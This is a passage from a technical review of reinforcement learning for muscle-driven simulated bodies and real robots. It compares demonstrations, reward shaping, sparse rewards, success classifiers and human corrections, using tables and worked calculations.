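| Adapted reference, QFlex alone | 100% | 11.0 million | 57 mm |
| Adapted reference, added noise | 100% | 8.1 million | 54 mm |

The first two sample counts understate the difficulty because they include each unsolved clip as a success at the 50-million limit. On a body this large, improving the reference demonstration saved at least 5 million samples, more than the roughly 3 million saved by adding the exploration method.

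A reference can be useful without being physically exact. Kong and Oishi checked each frame to see whether any permitted muscle activity and contact forces could produce the required motion. Only 3.64% of frames in the adapted references passed, compared with 0.34% in the standard ones, yet the policies learned to follow all 24 clips closely.

They also argue that larger action spaces make policy updates noisier. If each component of the update has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the total variance is $d\sigma^2$ for $d$ actions. The total variance for a policy controlling 700 muscles is then about 23 times that for a humanoid with 30 motors. This growth is linear, whereas the toy lock has exponential growth that tracking and shaping can both avoid by giving partial credit.

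### Redesigning the action space

In *Lambda-Hold Control*, Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) present the most direct challenge to the need for reference motion. In about an hour on one workstation, they trained a simulated body with 90 muscles to sprint. The policy had no reference motion, and its reward was little more than forward speed, reduced if the body drifted sideways. Earlier muscle-driven simulations had relied on recorded motion, penalties for effort, hand-designed reflexes or staged training to get human-like movement.

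Their approach was to change what the policy controls. Instead of setting how strongly each muscle contracts, it sets a threshold length $\lambda$ for each muscle. A built-in stretch reflex then computes the muscle's excitation $e$ from its current length $\ell$ and the speed $v$ at which it is lengthening:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\big(50(\ell - \lambda) + 0.1\max(0, v),\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Lengths are relative to a muscle's ideal length. If the threshold is 1.00, a motionless muscle with a length of 0.99 is inactive. At 1.01 it is at half its maximum excitation, and at 1.02 it is at its maximum.

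When a leg swings, the muscles along one side lengthen together, so the reflex activates them together. Random changes to the thresholds therefore produce coordinated movements, even without a recording to show which muscles work together. The idea comes from a long-standing theory of how the human nervous system controls movement.

The policy also makes fewer decisions. It chooses new thresholds when a foot touches or leaves the ground and usually once in between, and it never holds them for more than 0.15 seconds. A simulation step lasts 0.01 seconds, so one decision can replace as many as 15. The policy still outputs 90 numbers at each decision. In terms of the toy lock, the method shortens the task without reducing the action dimension, and the reflex makes each random trial more likely to be useful.

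To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues included a version that holds muscle excitations for the same intervals but has no reflex. Any advantage the full method has over this version must come from the reflex rather than from less frequent decisions. They report that the full method reached a wider range of body positions earlier in training than direct muscle control did.

This is good evidence that a muscle-driven body can learn human-like movement without a demonstration. It doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards, though, because the sprinter earns a reward for its speed at every step. The result also covers only sprinting, where the goal is easy to express as a number. Climbing stairs or opening a door might need a much more elaborate reward. The timing of decisions also depends on a regular gait, and Lee and colleagues leave open how to time decisions in other tasks.

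A related approach reduces the number of actions. Lee's team compared their method with one that controls the same 90 muscles through 30 numbers, each controlling either a fixed group of muscles or a single trunk muscle signal. Ou and colleagues trained a decoder, with the help of an expert, to turn a shorter list of numbers into commands for their 416-muscle body. With 128 numbers, the policy learned faster than with 416 and performed better under several levels of disturbance. Performance got worse with 64, 32 or 16 numbers, probably because the decoder could no longer produce all the commands the task required.

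These methods also use human or expert knowledge, but they put it into the action space instead of the reward or the starting states. A comparison between demonstrations and shaping can therefore depend heavily on the choice of action space, as it did for the humanoid that Park, Margolis and Agrawal tested with raw torques.

### Why the studies do not reveal a trend

Across these studies, training does not take longer on bodies with more muscles, which suggests that action dimension is not the main source of difficulty. *UniExo* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) trained a pair of legs with only 80 muscles and had plenty of reference motion, yet each skill took billions of steps.

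| Study | Muscles | What one policy learned | References | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 80 | One skill, such as turning | 108 to 428 clips | 2.9 to 4.9 billion steps |
| Lee and colleagues | 90 | Sprinting | None | About an hour |
| MuscleMimic | 416 | Walking, turning and running | 972 clips | 2 billion steps for 81% success |
| Kong and Oishi | 700 | One short clip | One clip | 8.1 million samples to first completion |

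The policy that controlled the most muscles needed the fewest samples, mainly because it learned only one clip and used an algorithm that reuses its data. These differences in task and algorithm are so large that they hide the effect of dimension.

Muscle count is also a poor measure of how much a policy has to coordinate. The 700-muscle body has only 43 independent coordinates, while the 416-muscle body has 72 degrees of freedom, many of them in the fingers.

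Earlier results have the same limitation. Across four tasks with the same 24-joint hand, DAPG learned between 3.5 and 29 times faster than training with a shaped reward. Task features other than the robot's body can therefore change the benefit of demonstrations about eightfold. FlashRFCL worked on both humanoids and robot arms, but it was not compared with training on a shaped reward.

These comparisons indicate that independent random noise works badly on bodies with many redundant muscles, and that reference motions are one effective remedy. Coordinated noise, value-guided exploration and better action spaces also help, sometimes without reference motions. None of these experiments shows that the advantage of demonstrations over a well-shaped reward grows with the size of the state or action space.

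### Varying dimension alone

The QFlex paper comes closest to isolating dimension, in a calculation rather than a training experiment. Wei and colleagues consider a flat chain of total length $L$, divided into $n$ equal links. They add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each joint and calculate that the position of the tip varies by

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2 L^2}{n}$$

For a chain 1 metre long with noise of 0.1 radians, the tip typically moves by 10 cm with one joint and about 3 cm with ten. Random exploration would therefore reach less of the surrounding space as joints are added.

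The calculation assumes that turning a joint moves the tip only by the length of one link. That is correct if each link keeps its direction when the others turn, but in an ordinary robot arm, turning the shoulder swings everything beyond it. For an outstretched arm, the same small-noise calculation gives a typical movement of about 20 cm with ten joints, more than with one. The original result is more convincing for muscles that share a joint, where independent noise does cancel out. The calculation involves no demonstrations, so it cannot show how their value changes.

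A direct test could split each muscle of one body into several parallel strands. With four strands per muscle, each with a quarter of the strength and its own command, the action dimension quadruples while the possible movements and the task stay the same. The researchers would have to adjust the noise, because independent noise in four strands partly cancels and has only half the effect on the joint. They could run the test with and without that adjustment to see how much of the difficulty comes from the cancellation.

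A second series of tests would unlock more joints while keeping the number of muscles per joint constant. Unlike splitting the muscles, this would make coordination harder. A third series would add redundant observations, and a fourth would lengthen the task. At each size, the researchers would train the same algorithm with a sparse reward and with a shaped reward, each with and without demonstrations. Each version would need the same tuning budget, since an untuned shaped reward would make demonstrations look better than they are.

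The important measurement is how the ratio of training steps with shaping to training steps with demonstrations changes as the body gets larger. Suppose shaping takes 10 million steps on a small body and 40 million on a large one. If demonstrations take 5 million and 20 million, they need half as many steps at both sizes, so their advantage does not depend on dimension. If they take 5 million and 6 million, their advantage grows from 2-fold to almost 7-fold, as Li, Hutter and Krause would predict.

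The MuscleMimic body already allows a rough version of this test. Switching off its finger muscles reduces the number of actions from 416 to 354, but also the degrees of freedom from 72 to 32, so any difference in training could come from the missing muscles or the missing joints. Fingers also have little to do with walking, so a task that needs the hands, such as catching a ball, would be more informative.

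## Practical conditions for replacing shaping with demonstrations

With no general rule for how the value of demonstrations changes with the size of a task, an engineer has to judge each task separately. Dropping the shaped reward is realistic when four conditions hold:

- The system can tell whether an attempt succeeded.
- A person or a program can produce a useful example.
- The examples include the hardest part of the task.
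- The learner's body and sensors allow it to do what the example shows.

These conditions are hardest to meet on real robots, where a shaped reward is also hardest to supply. The shaped reward for lifting a block depends on the block's height and its distance from the gripper. A simulator provides both values exactly, but a real robot has to estimate them from camera images. A rubber belt bends as the robot handles it, so it has no single position to measure.

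### Detecting success

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a success classifier, a network that detects from camera images whether the task is finished. For each task, a person steered the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate.

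A success classifier that is 95% accurate can still give mostly false rewards when successes are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on successes and failures alike. The classifier rewards 9 or 10 real successes and about 50 failures, so more than 80% of the rewards are false. Luo's team collected extra examples of the classifier's mistakes where necessary. Demonstrations also help by making the policy succeed more often, which increases the share of rewards that are true.

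Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, had coding agents write the success tests. A person describes what counts as success, and the agents write a program that uses one vision model to locate the objects and another to assess their state. These programs supplied every reward for picking up toy bricks and plugging in a cable. A person had to check their labels for putting earbuds in a charging case. The programs were not reliable enough for that task because an earbud in its slot looks the same as one resting on the case until the gripper lets go.

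### Tasks that need neither shaping nor demonstrations

If an untrained policy already reaches the goal often enough, a sparse reward can work alone. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the learner a reward of −1 at every step until it reached the goal, so the best policy is the fastest one. On a simulated two-joint arm, a shaped reward for getting close to the target sped up learning, but the policies trained with the sparse reward ended up reaching the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one.

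Their rule of thumb is that learning should work if the untrained policy reaches the goal at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. With a limit of 150 steps per attempt, that means about one attempt in 13 succeeds. At that rate, a replay buffer of 100,000 steps contains about 50 successes, and about one in eight random batches of 256 transitions includes a success.

The check takes 13 to 33 minutes on a real robot. Vasan's team applied it to two robot arms and two wheeled robots that had to move towards a target they could see. All four passed and learned from camera images in roughly one to four and a half hours of robot experience.

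One arm reached its target 13 times in 20,000 steps with a 6-second limit on each attempt, but only about 8 times with a 30-second limit, probably because an arm that wanders off wastes the rest of a long attempt. Changing the time limit takes almost no work, so an engineer can try it before collecting demonstrations.

These were all reaching tasks, though, and none required grasping or insertion. When Luo and colleagues trained robots on three harder tasks without demonstrations or human help, the success rate was 0% on all three. In later simulations, *The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO alone never got a car to the top of a hill. The car earned 100 points for reaching the top but received a small penalty for every push, so PPO learned to keep it still.

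### Demonstrations with human corrections

For tasks that fail this check, HIL-SERL, a system from Luo's team, combines a success classifier with 20 to 30 demonstrations and human corrections. It uses the RLPD algorithm to train on two sets of data, one from people and one from the robot's own experience. A person watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The system adds these corrections to both sets, but adds the robot's own actions only to the second.

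HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of its 12 individual tasks. The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6 hours. Imitation learning with a comparable amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%. Tasks that involved grasping also had a small penalty for using the gripper unnecessarily, so the reward was not purely sparse.

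For three of the tasks, the researchers compared HIL-SERL with versions that lacked some of the human input and with other methods that use demonstrations:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| DAPG, 200 demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Learned adjustments to a clone, 200 demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 97% |
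| Second policy beside a clone, 200 demonstrations | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections seem to explain most of HIL-SERL's lead over the other methods on the two assembly tasks, although Luo and colleagues attribute the lead partly to how freely HIL-SERL can depart from the demonstrations. Without corrections, the same learning algorithm averages 49% (second row), below the 57% for training a second policy beside a clone.

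Corrections start from mistakes the learner has just made, so they show it how to recover, which successful demonstrations seldom do. However, long corrections that end in success make the critic overestimate the value of the states before them. This can destabilise training, so the researchers advise short, specific corrections.

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) found that HIL-SERL failed to learn effectively on the task of plugging in an Ethernet cable. They attribute this to the length of the task, which takes hundreds of steps. HIL-SERL chooses one action at a time, so the value of a success spreads back slowly to earlier steps.

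### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large network trained on recordings from many tasks and often many robots. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of a new task, it usually succeeds some of the time, so it can start learning from a sparse reward immediately.

Xu's team fine-tuned such a model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task and then froze it. A small policy learned to adjust the model's proposed actions during the hardest part of the task, while a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. These attempts produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task. On the hardest task, driving in a screw, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

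Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, instead retrained the whole model on its own attempts, with human labels for success and some corrections. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 60 remaining steps, the robot acts for 10 steps, and the prediction is then 45. The robot has saved 5 steps compared with what the network expected, so its advantage is

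$$A = (-10 - 45) - (-60) = 5$$

Each action in the training data is labeled positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise. The model trains on both kinds but is asked for positive actions at test time, so it can learn from its failures without imitating them.

This more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. In a separate test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the model succeeded 97% of the time.

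Neither system needed a hand-written, task-specific shaped reward, but both depended on a great many demonstrations. Amin's team pretrained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

### The number and quality of examples

A starting policy that succeeds only a third of the time can be good enough to learn from a sparse reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACCRUE*, fine-tuned two foundation models on the same demonstrations of three simulated assembly tasks, then trained each with a sparse reward. One model's average success rate rose from 71% to 96%, and the other's rose from 35% to 91%. The models also had different designs, so the demonstrations were not the only thing affecting the final scores.

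More demonstrations do not always help. Luo's team found that a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations of flipping an object in a pan succeeded 47% of the time, and one cloned from 200 succeeded 46%. HIL-SERL's algorithm could not learn the dashboard task at all from 200 demonstrations without corrections. In simulation, FlashRFCL needed only one demonstration per task because it could start episodes from any state in that demonstration. A real robot usually can't do this, so a person has to supply more of the useful states through demonstrations or corrections.

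The variety of demonstrations may matter as well as their number. MuscleMimic did much better with its larger set of clips, but that set also added new kinds of movement. A cleaner test would keep the number of clips fixed and vary only what they show.

### Examples that miss the hard part

Su and colleagues had a robot sort ten toy bricks after fine-tuning it on a public dataset with larger bricks. The robot could approach, carry and place the small bricks, but it often didn't close its gripper far enough to hold them. The demonstrations covered almost all of the task but didn't show how far to close the gripper on smaller bricks.

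The researchers trained a small policy that only adjusted how far the gripper closed, and rewarded it for each brick it lifted. They did not record the whole task again because that would mostly have repeated what the robot could already do. After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82% of the bricks, up from 54%. On the cable task, 29 minutes of practice at aligning and inserting the plug raised success on the whole task from 50% to 95%.

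Rewarding one step at a time makes success much more frequent, as other staged rewards do. With the same amount of robot practice, three methods that mostly relied on a reward for the whole task did not clearly improve on the starting policy, and one made it worse.

This approach still requires hand-designed stages. An engineer has to find the steps that fail and specify when each begins, what counts as success and which movements the policy may change. Similarly, Nair's team needed a reward for each placed block to stack taller towers. With demonstrations, the engineer doesn't have to design stages for the parts of the task that already work.

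Practice can also cover too few situations. In the earbud experiment, the robot returned to almost the same position after each attempt, so it could learn a correction that worked only from there. Su's team periodically trained new networks on all the successes and a sample of the failures. Without this step, the robot succeeded less often at both the individual insertions and the whole task.

### Transferring an example to another body

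When a person records a demonstration by steering the robot, the robot can perform the movement. Someone has to convert a recording of a human body into movements the robot can perform, which researchers call retargeting.

Suppose a person reaches a cup with a straight 60 cm arm, and the robot's arm has two 40 cm segments. Copying the person's joint angles puts the robot's hand 20 cm beyond the cup. To reach the cup from the same shoulder position, the robot has to bend its elbow by about 83 degrees. A reward for matching the person's hand position would therefore favour reaching the cup, unlike a reward for matching the joint angles, which would favour overshooting it.

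Some mismatch between the reference and the learner is harmless. A simulated Atlas robot, for example, learned a backflip from a person's joint angles. Small changes to the reference can also help, as Kong and Oishi found with a 700-muscle model. Other references need more than small changes. For instance, one policy never managed to climb stairs from a recording.

The learner also needs the information the demonstrator used. A person who can see the whole table may reach straight for an object outside the robot's camera view. Copying that movement won't teach the robot to look for the object first, so the demonstrator should work from the robot's camera views where possible.

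### Finding a better strategy than the demonstrated one

A demonstration shows one way to succeed and may draw the learner away from a better one. In the demonstrations Xu's team collected, people inserted the Ethernet plug slowly. The fine-tuned model often touched the port, backed away, adjusted its position and tried again. After reinforcement learning, the robot usually pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug slightly. Nobody had demonstrated this. Half of the robot's insertions were faster than the fastest demonstration.

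The small policy could find this strategy because its training objective allowed it to depart from the model's proposed action $\tilde a$ at a cost:

$$\max_a\; Q(s,a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2$$

Suppose the cautious insertion has a value of 0.6 and the fast one 0.9, so switching to the fast one gains 0.3. The two are 0.8 apart on the action scale. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for switching is 0.064, so the fast insertion is still better. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty is 6.4, and the policy stays with the cautious one. Kim and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in simulation and $\beta = 10$ on real robots, where they considered staying close to the proposed actions especially important during contact.

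Removing the penalty makes learning slower or worse. On the Ethernet task, removing it caused the largest drop of any change Xu's team tested. In the simulated assembly tasks, Kim's team found that removing it lowered average success during training from 85% to 76%, but final success only from 96% to 94%. A weak penalty therefore seems to help mainly by keeping early exploration near actions that work.

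Even with no penalty, a learner may not discover a very different strategy if every strategy in between fails. Small random changes to the cautious insertion would then make it worse, so the learner would never try the fast one. Amin and colleagues describe their system's exploration as largely greedy, since it relies on the policy's randomness and on human corrections to find new solutions.

Other ways of using demonstrations restrict the final policy less, including resets to demonstrated states, imitation terms that fade during training, and potentials such as D-Shape's. By contrast, a method that can choose only among actions the frozen model already produces matched the success rate of the Xu team's method on the Ethernet task but was much slower.

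### Demonstrations made by machines

If no person can demonstrate the task, motion planners or searches such as GowU can sometimes produce the trajectories. OmniReset uses programmed starting states instead of trajectories.

Khan and colleagues used a decision model, which reads a description of a situation in words and picks one of several listed actions. The model had no training on their tasks and never saw the reward. Its choices served as demonstrations for a policy network, which PPO then trained on the task's own reward. Some policies started from plain cloning. Others also used DAgger, with the decision model as the expert. The table shows average returns, where higher is better:

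| Task | PPO alone | Decision model alone | Cloning, then PPO | DAgger, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 185 | 209 | 264 | 269 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Parking | −16.9 | −19.4 | −15.6 | −26.2 |
| Finding a goal, 4 rooms | 0 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Finding a goal, 6 rooms | 0 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The cloned policy for the spacecraft learned from a single landing. In each of seven tasks, at least one combined method beat PPO alone, and in five at least one also beat the decision model. The landing and parking tasks have shaped rewards, so they don't show that machine-made demonstrations can replace shaping. The hill and room tasks are better evidence, since PPO alone never reached the goal in any of them.

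The decision model continued to outperform the policy network in the rooms, possibly because it had more information. The description it received listed the doors already seen and its last five choices, while the policy network received only the current view and had no memory. If so, the policy network could not fully reproduce the demonstrations, however many it was given.

The parking result shows how misleading a shaped reward can be. PPO alone hit a wall in every evaluation episode, while the policies that started from demonstrations parked in about three-quarters of theirs. Yet the DAgger version had a lower average return than PPO alone, so choosing between them by return alone would have favored the policy that always crashed.

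Machine-made demonstrations also take human work. Someone has to write a program that turns each state into words, explain what every action does, and measure facts about the environment that the model can't infer. When Khan's team gave the decision model the raw numbers that PPO receives, the model reached the goal in none of 100 test episodes in the four-room task. The engineering moved to an earlier stage, as it did for the pen-turning demonstrations, which came from a policy trained on a shaped reward.

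### Where the human effort goes

No study here measures how many hours people spend on demonstrations and on reward design for the same task. The reported figures do show what kind of work a sparse reward leaves for people to do on real robots:

| System | Before practice | During practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | About 5 minutes of classifier data, 20–30 demonstrations | Corrections and some resets | 1–2.5 hours for most tasks |
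| Xu and colleagues | 1–10 hours of demonstrations | Success labels, resets, handing over control, optional corrections | 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data |
| Su and colleagues | Demonstrations, choosing and describing the difficult steps | Some resets, checking earbud labels | 17 and 29 minutes on two tasks |
| Kim and colleagues | 5 or 10 demonstrations per task | Success labels | Tens of minutes per task |

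With HIL-SERL, supervising the robot takes more work than giving the demonstrations. Thirty demonstrations of 10 seconds each contain five minutes of movement, but someone then has to watch the robot for an hour or more. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), people controlled a mobile robot for roughly 15–20% of the steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. The person still has to be present during the remaining steps, unless the robot can recognise when it needs help.

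Robots that start from foundation models need little practice because people have already recorded many demonstrations. The starting policies in *BEE* (2026) learned from 200 to 900 demonstrations per task. At 30 seconds each, 900 demonstrations would take seven and a half hours to record, not counting resets. Reusing what a robot learned on earlier tasks can shorten practice on later ones. Kim's team cut the robot time needed for each new assembly task by 31% to 69% by keeping the same small policy and critic from one task to the next.

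Automated reward search takes little human time, but it needs a simulator and a reliable measure of success. If a good simulator exists, it may be easier to try this search before recording demonstrations. If the task involves a flexible belt or a tight plug that the simulator models inaccurately, a person may be able to demonstrate the task in minutes, while building an accurate simulator could take far longer than either demonstrations or reward design.
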